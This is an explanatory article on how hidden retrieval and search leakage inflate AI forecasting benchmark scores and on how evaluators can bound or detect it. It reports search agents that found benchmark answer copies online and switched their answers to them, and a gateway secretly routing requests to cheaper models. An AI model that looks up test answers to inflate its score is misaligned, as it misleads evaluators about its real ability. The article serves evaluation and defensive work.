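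If single forecasts have a standard deviation of σ and any two trials have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n trials is

σ² / n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With σ = 0.10 and five independent trials (ρ = 0), the variance of the average forecast is 0.002. If a cache returns the first answer four more times (ρ = 1), the variance stays at 0.01, as if the evaluator had asked once, and the expected Brier score is worse by the difference, 0.008. The evaluator would see five identical forecasts and could conclude that the model is perfectly consistent. A semantic cache would create the same impression when an evaluator rephrases a question to check whether the answer changes.

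A lucky or contaminated answer also counts several times when a response cache repeats it. In the Monaco Grand Prix case, a cache could have turned a single discovery of the early report into three perfect answers. OpenRouter returns stored answers word for word even if the user asks for more randomness, but it marks them as cache hits and reports zero tokens.

Dai and colleagues still use caches, which make experiments cheaper and easier to repeat. Their software, Mnimi, stores a series of independent answers to each prompt. Within a run, each new trial can take the next answer in the series, and a later run can replay the whole series exactly. In their test on 100 programming problems, the first run cost $1.10 and the replay cost nothing. But Mnimi runs on the researcher's own machine and relies on the provider for independent answers, so an evaluator still has to turn off any response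 cache between Mnimi and the model, for example with the header that makes Cloudflare's gateway skip its cache.

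## How far does leaked evidence move a score?

The available measurements come from visible search, where researchers could read the pages a model received, so they only indicate what a hidden search could do. They measure how much a model gains from post-cutoff information once it has it, not how often a provider's server would supply any. Most of these experiments had a date limit and a content filter. A hidden search would probably have neither, so it could easily distort scores more on the questions where it ran.

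### What gets past a date limit

Many evaluators rely on a search engine's date filter to keep later pages out. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and set each cutoff at the day the question opened. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries per question, then collected about 100 pages per question through Google's `before:` filter and slightly fewer through DuckDuckGo's date range.

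A second model call graded each page. The grader, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, saw the question, the correct answer, the cutoff and the page, and gave a score from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing from after the cutoff, or nothing relevant
- 1: later information on the topic that wouldn't change a forecast
- 2: a weak hint
- 3: a major clue, or decisive information about part of the question
- 4: the answer itself

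About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The table shows how many questions had at least one page at each level.

| At least one page with | Google (393 questions) | DuckDuckGo (389 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

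These figures are shares of questions, and a question counts if even one page in a hundred leaks. An agent that opens only ten pages will often miss that page. On 134 pages that two people had labelled, the grader matched their score 76.1% of the time, though most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

Some pages leaked later information because their owners kept updating them. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that contained no later information itself, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

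Other pages had the wrong date. One page gave its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so an evaluator who checked its date would still have let it in. Finally, a page can leak an answer by omission. A CNN timeline of the US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war, which almost answers a question about whether war would break out by 2024.

Leakage was more common with older cutoffs, presumably because the pages had had more time to change. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, and 26.6% when it was in 2025.

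A search engine can also leak later information through its choice of pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Such a page can contain no later information, and so would score 0 on the scale above, but its high ranking still hints at later events.

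They also point out that removing leaky pages can make a test too easy. Suppose an article originally gave good reasons to expect the wrong outcome, and its publisher later added the result. A content filter would remove the whole article, including the misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh.

### What leaked pages do to a forecast

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer, and gave gpt-oss-120b different selections of the pages from Google. The model's training had ended before these questions opened.

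| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

When given clean pages, the model scored barely better than 0.25, the score it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its mean score more than halved with about five leaky pages, a large improvement because lower scores are better.

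The medians show that the model usually gave the correct outcome a high probability, about 88% for a Brier score of 0.014. The means are much higher because a few forecasts were badly wrong. A forecast of 90% for something that didn't happen scores 0.81, as much as 58 median forecasts combined. El Lahib and colleagues think the score-3 pages helped by confirming the score-4 pages, so that misreading a single page was less likely to mislead the model.

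The Brier score improvement of about 0.13 applies to questions that leaked badly. El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions because an answer page existed for each. In the leaky conditions, the model got the leaky pages without the seventy or so clean ones that would normally accompany them. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. If a tenth of the questions in a test leaked this badly, the test's mean Brier score would improve by about 0.013.

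### The same questions with and without a content filter

Ma and colleagues' comparison is closer to an ordinary forecasting test, because the models wrote their own queries and received whatever mix of pages came back. Four models answered 300 questions three times under each of three conditions, which makes 10,800 predictions. The conditions were no search, search with a date limit and a content filter, and search with only the date limit.

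The score here is the percentage of available points earned. The models chose from fixed options, and harder question types carried more points. Random guessing would score about 34.

Ma and colleagues froze the search results because day-to-day changes in them could have distorted the comparison. For each model, question and trial, they stored the unfiltered results of earlier searches. A model that repeated an earlier query got the stored results for that query. For any other query, it got the five stored results that shared the most words with the query. In the filtered condition, they then used another model's verdicts to decide which of these results to remove.

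| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only | Gain from filtered search (95% interval) | Further gain without the filter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.45 | 56.10 | 72.45 | 10.65 (6.40 to 15.01) | 16.35 (12.55 to 20.04) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.45 | 58.09 | 73.21 | 16.64 (11.52 to 21.66) | 15.12 (10.85 to 19.15) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.23 | 60.79 | 73.44 | 18.56 (13.80 to 23.20) | 12.65 (8.97 to 16.39) |
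| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.07 | 58.93 | 72.03 | 17.85 (13.20 to 22.35) | 13.10 (9.59 to 16.86) |

Switching off the filter raised every model's score by at least 12.65 points. In the main benchmark, where all 27 configurations used the filter, the best scored 68.7 and the worst 57.7, a spread of 11.0 points. An evaluator who tested the weakest configuration without the filter and the strongest with it could therefore rank the weakest higher.

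Filtered search helped these models a lot, but clean pages did not help gpt-oss-120b. Different cutoffs may explain much of the gap. Ma and colleagues allowed pages up to the day before the answer became known, when there is usually plenty of relevant news. El Lahib and colleagues stopped at the day the question opened, which could be months earlier.

Ma and colleagues don't treat the last column of the table as the effect of leakage, because their filter also removes legitimate evidence. Its instructions are to drop any result that mentions a scheduled event or speculation about a date after the cutoff, and to drop anything doubtful. The filter therefore removes a preview of next week's match, which would be useful to a forecaster. It also removes whole results, so one late sentence can remove a page of useful background.

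The filter also makes obvious mistakes. In the Hugo Awards case, it removed a page from September 2025 because it treated that date as later than April 2026. Overall, it kept only 40.4% to 42.8% of the stored results, and nothing replaced the ones it removed. The models could also write different queries after reading different pages, so the filter's decisions are not the only difference between the two conditions.

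The gap therefore reflects both leaked answers and lost evidence, in unknown proportions. The table suggests that leaked answers are a large part of it. The four models' scores were up to 4.7 points apart with the filter but within 1.5 points of each other without it, as one would expect if all four were reading many of the same leaked answers. But better evidence of any kind might also bring the scores closer together.

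### Search with no date limit at all

In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the closest visible equivalent to a hidden search. They gave five models 61 questions that had already resolved, first with unrestricted web access and then with a filter on every search result and page.

Four of the five models scored between 60 and 69 out of 100 on the open web, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 48. With the filter, all five scored 25 to 37 points lower. GPT-5.4 scored about 15 with no web access, 33 with filtered access and 64 with open access, so removing the filter raised its score more than adding filtered access did.

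The drop was smallest on questions with only a few options, where a model can do fairly well by guessing. It was generally largest on open-ended and numerical questions, such as the highest price of a share on a given day. Even when a date filter is available, it is little use for that kind of question, because a page of historical share prices keeps the same address and an old date in the search index while its table grows to include the day in question.

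Even with open web access, the models scored well below perfect. Some pages had disappeared or gone behind paywalls, some searches missed the relevant pages, and sometimes a model found the right page but misread or discounted it. A model with hidden search would face the same obstacles, so an unimpressive score doesn't show that an endpoint lacks web access.

This gap has the same weakness as the previous one, and it may be worse here. The filter that Chai and colleagues use is given the correct answer and removes anything that strongly implies it. It could easily remove a genuine forecast, published before the cutoff, that happened to be right. In defense of the filtered scores, they report a close correlation with scores on live questions (r = 0.92). But that figure comes from only 11 runs of five systems, compared with one week of live results, and it shows that the filtered test ranks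 systems sensibly, not that its scores are at the right level.

### What remains after filtering

Filters also let some leaks through. Ma and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 search results that had passed the filter in their main benchmark. GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as stating a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 flags and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had not flagged.

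Nobody checked the other 8,863 results by hand, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. If a random sample of 1,000 contains no leaks, the rate in the group it came from is probably below about 0.3%. That would allow for up to around 30 missed leaks and a total of up to about 1.7%, assuming the reviewers would have recognised a leak.

The audit counted only facts about events that had already happened, not forecasts, schedules or suspicious gaps in a timeline. It would also have missed the Monaco Grand Prix report, which appeared on a permitted day.

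A rate per search result is also lower than the rate per forecast. In the frozen collections for the controlled comparison, about seven results per trial survived the filter. If 1.37% of results leak and the leaks fall independently, the chance that a trial contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁷ ≈ 0.09

or about one trial in eleven. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share of affected trials smaller, and many leaked facts will have no bearing on the answer. Still, 1.37% sounds more reassuring than it should.

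Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports a similar rate for a forecasting system with four defences: a date limit on search, a model that checks the results, date limits on data tools, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. A second model still found post-cutoff information in 1.5% of the results that got through. Neither rate includes information that a provider's server might add.

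### Leaks that barely change the score

The effect depends heavily on the task. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, developed a way to measure how much of a model's reasoning rests on leaked information. They split its written explanation into separate claims and check when each became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction. This contribution, φ, is called a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. The leaked share is

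Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the cutoff and 0 if it didn't. Suppose three claims have contributions of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and only the first leaked. The leaked share is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

They applied this to 827 questions that resolved after all three tested models had been trained. Without search, the leaked share was below 1%. With date-limited search it rose to 16.7–18.5%, so the leaks must have come from the search results. However, the method can only count what a model writes down, and models can use later knowledge without mentioning it.

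On another 1,942 older questions, Zhang and colleagues compared date-limited search with a system that also checks each claim and discards leaked ones. Removing the leaks made the Brier score worse by only 0.003 to 0.015, depending on the model. This average includes questions where search leaked nothing useful. The models' training data also covered these events, so they may have been able to answer many of the questions without the leaks.

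Two of three smaller tests with Qwen3.5-35B show how much the effect of removing leaks depends on the subject. In the test on 100 US Supreme Court cases, 32.5% of the decisive reasoning was leaked, but removing the leaks lowered performance only from 0.835 to 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The briefs and earlier rulings already contained most of what the model could use. In the test on the salaries of 137 basketball players, removing the leaks lowered performance from 0.889 to 0.695.

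In the third test, the model had to rank companies by their share returns over the six months from December 2019. Nobody at the start of that period could have allowed for the pandemic. Leaked claims made up 73.3% of the decisive reasoning, and removing them cut performance from 0.724 to 0.613. Random ranking would average 0.5, so nearly half of the apparent skill disappeared. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction measured on court cases to share prices.

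### When the test's own answers are online

A search can also find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the AI search company Perplexity in May and June 2025. The agents answered questions from three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard expert questions; SimpleQA, which tests short facts; and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. None of these benchmarks tests forecasting, but Perplexity's software ran the searches, as it would in a hidden search. Unlike in a hidden search, Perplexity returned a list of sources.

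The lists showed that agents found copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA. In some logs, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and switched to it.

On HLE, the agents did better on the questions where they had found a copy, by more than 20 percentage points in one case. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since 3.4% of questions were affected, the drop lowers the overall HLE score by roughly half a point at most.

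Blocking one site doesn't solve the problem, because copies and discussions of the questions exist elsewhere. When Han and colleagues limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell. Some of that drop may come from losing later pages about the questions, and some from losing useful sources. Their count of affected questions is a minimum, because they looked only for Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name.

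The rate also depends on the search software. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never returned a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's previews.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at page contents as well as addresses, using six sets of medical questions. Finding the answer helped the agent, but finding a page connected with the benchmark didn't reliably help, and on two of the six sets the agent did worse on the questions where it found one. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter. Its accuracy was about 19% just before it read a page containing the answer and 79% just after, although the researchers counted a step with no answer yet as wrong.

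Their largest estimate is that leaked evidence inflated the overall score by up to 4%, on 149 questions from HLE. That seems too high if it refers to copied answers, because they found explicit answers to only three of those questions, and three questions can add at most about two percentage points.

A large leak can also barely change the score. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. On 60 of them, it visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, because it could already answer nearly all the questions. A small gain from search is therefore poor evidence that a model saw no answers.

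## Does one hidden retrieval invalidate the whole test?

Whether one hidden retrieval invalidates the test depends on what the evaluator claims. If the claim is that no post-cutoff information reached the model, a single retrieval of such information refutes it, because the claim covers every text the model read in every trial. A claim that the model gets about 60% of these questions right is approximate, so it can still hold despite some leaks if the evaluator knows roughly how many there were.

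The audit by Ma and colleagues showed that the strict claim can be false even when a test's search is visible and filtered. The leaked information may be unrelated to the question. If a page about the Hugo Awards also mentions a football result from the following week, the strict claim is false, but the result doesn't help the model name the finalists.

The effect of a leak also depends on how many questions a claim rests on. If a developer advertises that its model foresaw a particular ceasefire, one hidden search that found the outcome would make that claim worthless. But if the developer reports average accuracy over 300 questions, a leak on one can change the result by at most a third of a percentage point.

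### How much a few leaks can add

Let a be the model's accuracy without leaked evidence, b its accuracy with leaked evidence, and h the share of questions it answers with leaked evidence. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − h)a + hb

This is a simple case of Huber's contamination model. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) gives the general form as P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution the researcher wants to study, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the share of the data from Q.

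As an illustration, take a = 0.60, b = 0.95 and h = 0.10:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.635

Leaks on a tenth of the questions add 3.5 percentage points.

A b of 0.95 is realistic when the leak states the answer. The agent's final answer was right about 95% of the time when it had read a page containing the answer to one of the Indian medical exam questions that Wang and colleagues used. It was right on only 17 of 23 such questions from MedXpertQA, a harder medical set. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent at first. b would usually be lower for clues that don't state the answer.

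Small leaks can easily change a ranking. Suppose model A would score 0.62 without leaks and model B would score 0.60, and only B's endpoint leaks. B overtakes A once

0.35h > 0.02, or h > 5.7%

In a test of 300 questions, that takes 18 leaked questions. If both models leaked on the same share of questions and had the same b, A would stay ahead. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that rankings in a flawed forecasting test may survive if the flaw affects every system, but some systems may exploit it more than others. Gaps the size of A's lead are common at the top of a leaderboard. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

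Adding more questions makes the problem harder to notice. With 300 questions, the 95% interval around an observed accuracy of 0.635 runs from about 0.58 to 0.69, which still includes the true accuracy of 0.60. With 10,000 questions and the same share of leaks, the interval runs from about 0.626 to 0.644, so the estimate looks more precise even though the interval no longer includes the true accuracy.

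### Why scores alone can't reveal h

An evaluator who sees only the 0.635 can't work backwards to h. If b is 0.95, all of these fit the score equally well:

- a = 0.635 with no leaks
- a = 0.60 with leaks on 10% of questions
- a = 0.50 with leaks on 30% of questions

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves a more general version of this for leaks from training data. Forecasts and outcomes alone can't establish how much error a model would have made on possibly leaked questions if it had used only legitimate information. They show only that this error lies between the measured error and the maximum. If the measured Brier score is 0.12, the score without leaked information could be anything from 0.12 to 1, and collecting more questions doesn't narrow the range.

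Evaluators often look for training leaks by checking whether a model's scores drop on events after its knowledge cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that scores can drop without any leak. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so training could not have included the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. They attribute this to recency, since a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff than about later ones.

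Their proof assumes a fixed model that can't search. For such a model, at least the questions resolved after the cutoff are clean. Hidden search removes that clean group because it can reveal any outcome that is online on the day of the test.

### Leaks are not spread evenly

In the 3.5-point example, we assumed that the leaked questions were as hard as the others. In general, leaks raise the score by h(b − c), where c is the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked questions without the leaks. With h = 0.10 and b = 0.95, leaks on easy questions (c = 0.90) add half a point, while leaks on hard ones (c = 0.30) add 6.5 points.

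The Brier score is even more sensitive to where leaks fall. Zhang and Stadie treat leaked information as something that pulls a forecast part of the way, w, from the honest probability toward the outcome. If the honest forecast would have had a penalty of e, the leak reduces that penalty by

e × w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecast gives an event a probability of 0.30 and the event happens. The penalty is 0.49. A clue that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.65, cuts the penalty to about 0.12, which is three quarters of the reduction that knowing the outcome would bring. If the honest forecast was already 0.90, the penalty was only 0.01, so even a page stating the result could reduce it by no more than 0.01.

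Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. With 64 documents per question, training on the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The gain on the hardest fifth was smaller than the formula predicted. These leaks came through training, but the same arithmetic applies to any retrieved clue that moves a forecast toward the outcome rather than away from it.

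A hidden search can leak only what it can find, so its leaks would probably cluster on questions with widely reported outcomes, such as elections and share prices. The questions affected depend on the provider's search software. On the same 100 MedQA questions, Wang and colleagues found leak rates of 60% for Gemini Deep Research, 9% for Step Deep Research and 0% for Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical index PubMed. But Valyu's rate was 78% on questions written from PubMed articles. An evaluator therefore can't apply one provider's leak rate to another.

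Leaks can also differ between models that use the same search system. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested several language models in a system where the model searches for news and then makes a forecast. They used 1,610 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best Brier score of the models, 0.1076, and also beat the market prices, which scored 0.1106. They then found from the search records that 17.09% of the news queries had returned post-cutoff information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result "a mirage".

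### From search results to trials

In that case, leaks in 17% of queries affected 57% of questions. The previous section estimated a similar effect for Ma and colleagues' test, where a leak rate of 1.37% per filtered result gave a trial with seven results about a 9% chance of containing a leak. The table extends that illustration to other numbers of results, again assuming that leaks are independent.

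| Results the model reads | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 2,400 | Almost 100%, with about 33 leaks expected |

Ma and colleagues allowed four searches of five results each, or 20 results per trial. Their filter kept about 40% of results in the controlled comparison, which would leave roughly eight per trial, so eight is a better estimate than 20 of how many results the model read. The 24% figure would apply to a test that let the model read 20 results that had passed the filter.

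The last row represents 300 questions with eight results each. In that case, the strict claim is almost certainly false for the whole test, even though about nine trials in ten contain no leak.

Even when every model has the same search allowance, models that search more have more chances to retrieve a leak. Under Ma and colleagues' rules, GPT-OSS 120B averaged 2.2 searches per trial on its low reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4 averaged 4.0 on high. If the filter kept 41% of results for both, their chances of receiving at least one leak would be about 6% and 11%.

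None of these percentages is a value for h, which counts only questions where the model used leaked evidence to answer.

### What logs can rescue

A partly leaky test can support a useful conclusion if the evaluator has logs of what the model read. Alur and colleagues measured leakage in their main system, which used OpenAI's o3. They had a language model flag suspicious search responses, checked 502 responses by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked. Removing everything flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question that had at least five flags, and the score rose only to 0.1166.

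These checks are less conservative than they look. In the hand-checked sample, the flagging model caught only 16 of 25 real leaks, so removing the flagged responses probably left about a third of the leaks in place. The harsher check also made no changes to questions with fewer than five flags. Still, removing most of the leaks made almost no difference, so the remaining leaks would need a much larger effect to change the conclusion.

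A live test supports the same conclusion. On 64 unresolved questions, the system scored 0.1002 with search, and the market scored 0.1111. Search could not have leaked those outcomes, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system beat the market.

An evaluator can also calculate the most that leaks could have raised the accuracy. If the logs show that leaks affected at most a share H of the questions, they added at most H, even if every leak turned a wrong answer into a right one. The next table shows the results for an observed accuracy of 0.635. Its middle column assumes that b is 0.95 and that the leaked questions are of ordinary difficulty.

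| Share of questions affected | Likely accuracy without leaks | Lowest possible accuracy without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.629 | 0.615 |
| 5% | 0.618 | 0.585 |
| 10% | 0.600 | 0.535 |
| 20% | 0.556 | 0.435 |

If leaks affected up to 10% of questions, the evaluator can still say that the model gets more than half of all questions right, but not more than 55%. To say that one model beats another, the evaluator needs the winner's lead to be larger than the winner's H, provided that leaks never made the other model's answers worse.

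The limit doesn't have to be the same for every question. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies data in which each point has its own probability of being wrong, and shows that approximate upper limits on those probabilities can be enough. Suppose a test has 50 questions about share prices, each with at most a 40% chance of a leak, and 250 others with at most a 2% chance. The expected number of affected questions is at most 20 + 5 = 25, or about 8% of the test. Dropping the share-price questions lowers the maximum expected share to 2%.

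However, the remaining questions then don't measure how well the model forecasts share prices. Dropping questions after seeing the answers also lets the evaluator choose a convenient result. Ma and colleagues kept the Monaco Grand Prix question in their scores for a similar reason, and say that any smaller set would need a separate analysis. It is safer to write the rule for dropping questions before looking at the answers, and to drop the same questions for every model.

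Zhang and Stadie try to correct the score instead. They compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, estimate how much the leaks helped, and add that amount back to the Brier score. The comparison model has to be a good match. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated leak for one Qwen model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched model had shown no significant leak. Even with the better match, they could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Those thresholds are all larger than the 0.029 gap between the best and worst of six other models that Alur and colleagues tried in their system.

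When retrieval is hidden, the evaluator has no search log from which to set H. Without other evidence, H could be as high as 100%, in which case the lowest possible accuracy without leaks is zero. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that the flaws they found inflated published results, but argue that a score is hard to trust when the model could have taken a shortcut. Han and colleagues also think the loss of trust matters more than the few points their leaks added.

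A provider's documentation may give an evaluator good reason to think that h is close to zero, and the score may well be accurate. But the evaluator is then assuming a value for h rather than measuring it, and should state that assumption alongside the score.

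## How can an evaluator detect hidden retrieval from outside?

Without the provider's logs, an evaluator can still look for signs that an endpoint fetches outside text. Some signs appear in the responses the test already produces. Finding others requires probes, which are requests meant to show how the endpoint behaves rather than to score the model. Ma and colleagues recorded 415 diagnostic probes alongside their benchmark, and the tokens for those probes cost about a dollar.

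### Citations, tool counts and billed tokens

The evaluator saves every response in full, searches it for citations, source lists and records of tool use, and compares these with the log of their own search tool. A search that appears in a response but that the evaluator's software never ran is close to proof of retrieval on the server. Han and colleagues used Perplexity's source lists in a similar way to find copies of benchmark questions.

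A citation in the text of an answer is weaker evidence of retrieval, because models sometimes invent sources. The evaluator should open the cited page and check whether the answer contains information from it that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

Token counts can reveal added text that the response doesn't mention. The evaluator counts the tokens in each prompt with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and subtracts this count from the number of input tokens billed. The difference is normally small and steady, since it comes from formatting and any fixed instructions. If it is between 12 and 15 tokens for 299 questions but 3,850 for the Hugo question, something has added several pages of text to that one prompt.

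The token count doesn't show what the added text was, and a long safety instruction could look the same as a retrieved document. The check also relies on the provider's own figures, so it misses any text that the provider adds without billing for it. Records can have gaps too. In Ma and colleagues' ledger, 284 of 84,188 forecasting requests (about one in 300) came back without token counts, and the retrievals an evaluator is looking for may be just as rare.

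### Questions about events after the knowledge cutoff

The evaluator can also ask questions about events that nobody could have predicted, dated from well before the model's knowledge cutoff up to yesterday. They send the questions without enabling a search tool and plot accuracy against event date. Without retrieval, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing soon after the training data ends. If the endpoint searches when needed, accuracy should stay high.

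*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate when models' training ended. The researchers had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven per week of news. One asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. Another model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct one, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

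For xAI's Grok 4, the average was about 1.7 until late 2024. It then fell in two steps, in November 2024 and January 2025, while the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. xAI had given November 2024 as the cutoff, but the model's own answer was a date one year before that, so asking a model for its cutoff can't replace testing it.

A drop like this is also evidence against hidden search, because an endpoint that looked up every question would have answered the later ones too. It doesn't rule out occasional searches.

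A few correct answers after the drop don't prove retrieval either. Pęzik and colleagues tested a Polish model on 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and it got full marks on 20 of them (7.9%). They attributed this to guessing and grading errors. One question asked which of two players had won a US Open semi-final, which a model can guess correctly half the time. Another asked for the date of George Foreman's death, and the grader might accept an answer that he was still alive. An evaluator who counted every correct answer as a retrieval could therefore report 20 retrievals from an endpoint that had made none. Questions with many possible answers, such as exact scores, would reduce this error.

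### Training that ran later than disclosed

The main source of false alarms is training on data from after the stated cutoff, which can let a model answer correctly about later events without a search.

Pęzik and colleagues credit *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) with introducing the "effective cutoff". *Dated Data* measured how well models predicted text from different periods and found that the effective cutoff could differ considerably from the stated one, partly because recent web crawls contain a lot of old material. This method needs the model's internal probabilities, so it works mainly for models with public weights, while *LLMLagBench* needs only the model's answers.

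The table shows some of the dates from *LLMLagBench*.

| Model | Provider's cutoff | Dates at which accuracy dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
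| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Most of the detected cutoffs are earlier than the stated ones, perhaps because training data contains relatively little about the last few months it covers. But cutoffs that are later than stated make retrieval harder to detect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data apparently included some information about events up to seven months after its stated cutoff. An evaluator who trusted that cutoff might have suspected a search when the model correctly answered questions about early 2022.

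Repeating the test later can distinguish training from live search, because training stops at a fixed date while live search keeps returning new information. Suppose a model released in August answers questions about events up to March and fails on everything later. If it still fails on events after March when the evaluator repeats the test in December, training is the likely explanation. If a model instead answers questions about the previous week in both tests, something must be supplying new information. The provider could also have updated the model without announcing it, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that release dates are less reliable for models available only through an API. However, an ordinary update would not include news from the previous night.

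Correct decimals also don't prove that a model looked a number up. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) asked models without a search tool for the US stock market's monthly return above the risk-free rate, giving them only the month and the name of the series. Claude Opus 4.7's answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the published figures, and 60% of them were within a quarter of a percentage point. GPT-5.4's answers had a correlation of 0.94, and 48% were that close.

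These models ran behind commercial APIs, so the lack of a search tool doesn't by itself prove that they were remembering. Two other results make memory more likely. The models did much worse on related series from the same public data library, and a search that found one series should have found the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also recall monthly values but ranked two months correctly only 52.5% of the time, which should be easy for a model with both figures in its context.

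Kotawala also asked about 14 months from 2025 and 2026. Opus gave a number for 57% of them and Sonnet for 21%, again unlike a model with live search. The numbers they gave were still very accurate, but Sonnet answered for only about three months, too few for a meaningful correlation.

Direct questions can also fail to reveal a model's knowledge. Kotawala trained a small Qwen model on invented monthly figures and compared what it wrote with the probabilities it gave to a short list of candidate values. In one run where each figure appeared five times in the training text, the model ranked the true value first for 29 of 30 months but wrote it for only 5. Standing instructions can also hide knowledge. One line discouraging such answers blocked 479 of 480 attempts to get the market figures out of Opus and Sonnet. A provider's hidden instructions could have a similar effect, so "I don't know"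 is weak evidence that an endpoint lacks access to the answer.

### Values published minutes earlier

An evaluator can rule out late training as the source of a correct answer by asking for a value that didn't exist when the model was released. The value should be impossible to predict and easy to find online, such as the winning numbers in a lottery drawn that evening. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, so a correct answer almost certainly means that outside information reached the model, as long as neither the prompt nor the evaluator's own tools supplied it.

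A wrong answer or a refusal proves much less, because the search engine may not have indexed the result yet, or the provider may use stored pages from last week. It is therefore better to ask about draws from ten minutes, a day, a week and a month ago, all after the model's release. If the endpoint returns the older results but not the latest one, it probably uses an index that updates slowly.

This probe is based on how search works rather than on the published audits discussed in this section, so an evaluator has to measure how often it fails to detect search. They can do this by sending the same questions to a version of the endpoint with search openly switched on. They also need to measure how often a model without search guesses the answers correctly, especially if the questions ask for more predictable values, such as yesterday's temperature in Madrid.

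A formula from research on model substitution can combine these rates. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, wanted to estimate the share of requests that a gateway secretly sends to a cheaper model. Applied to retrieval, their estimate is

r = (f − α) / (q − α)

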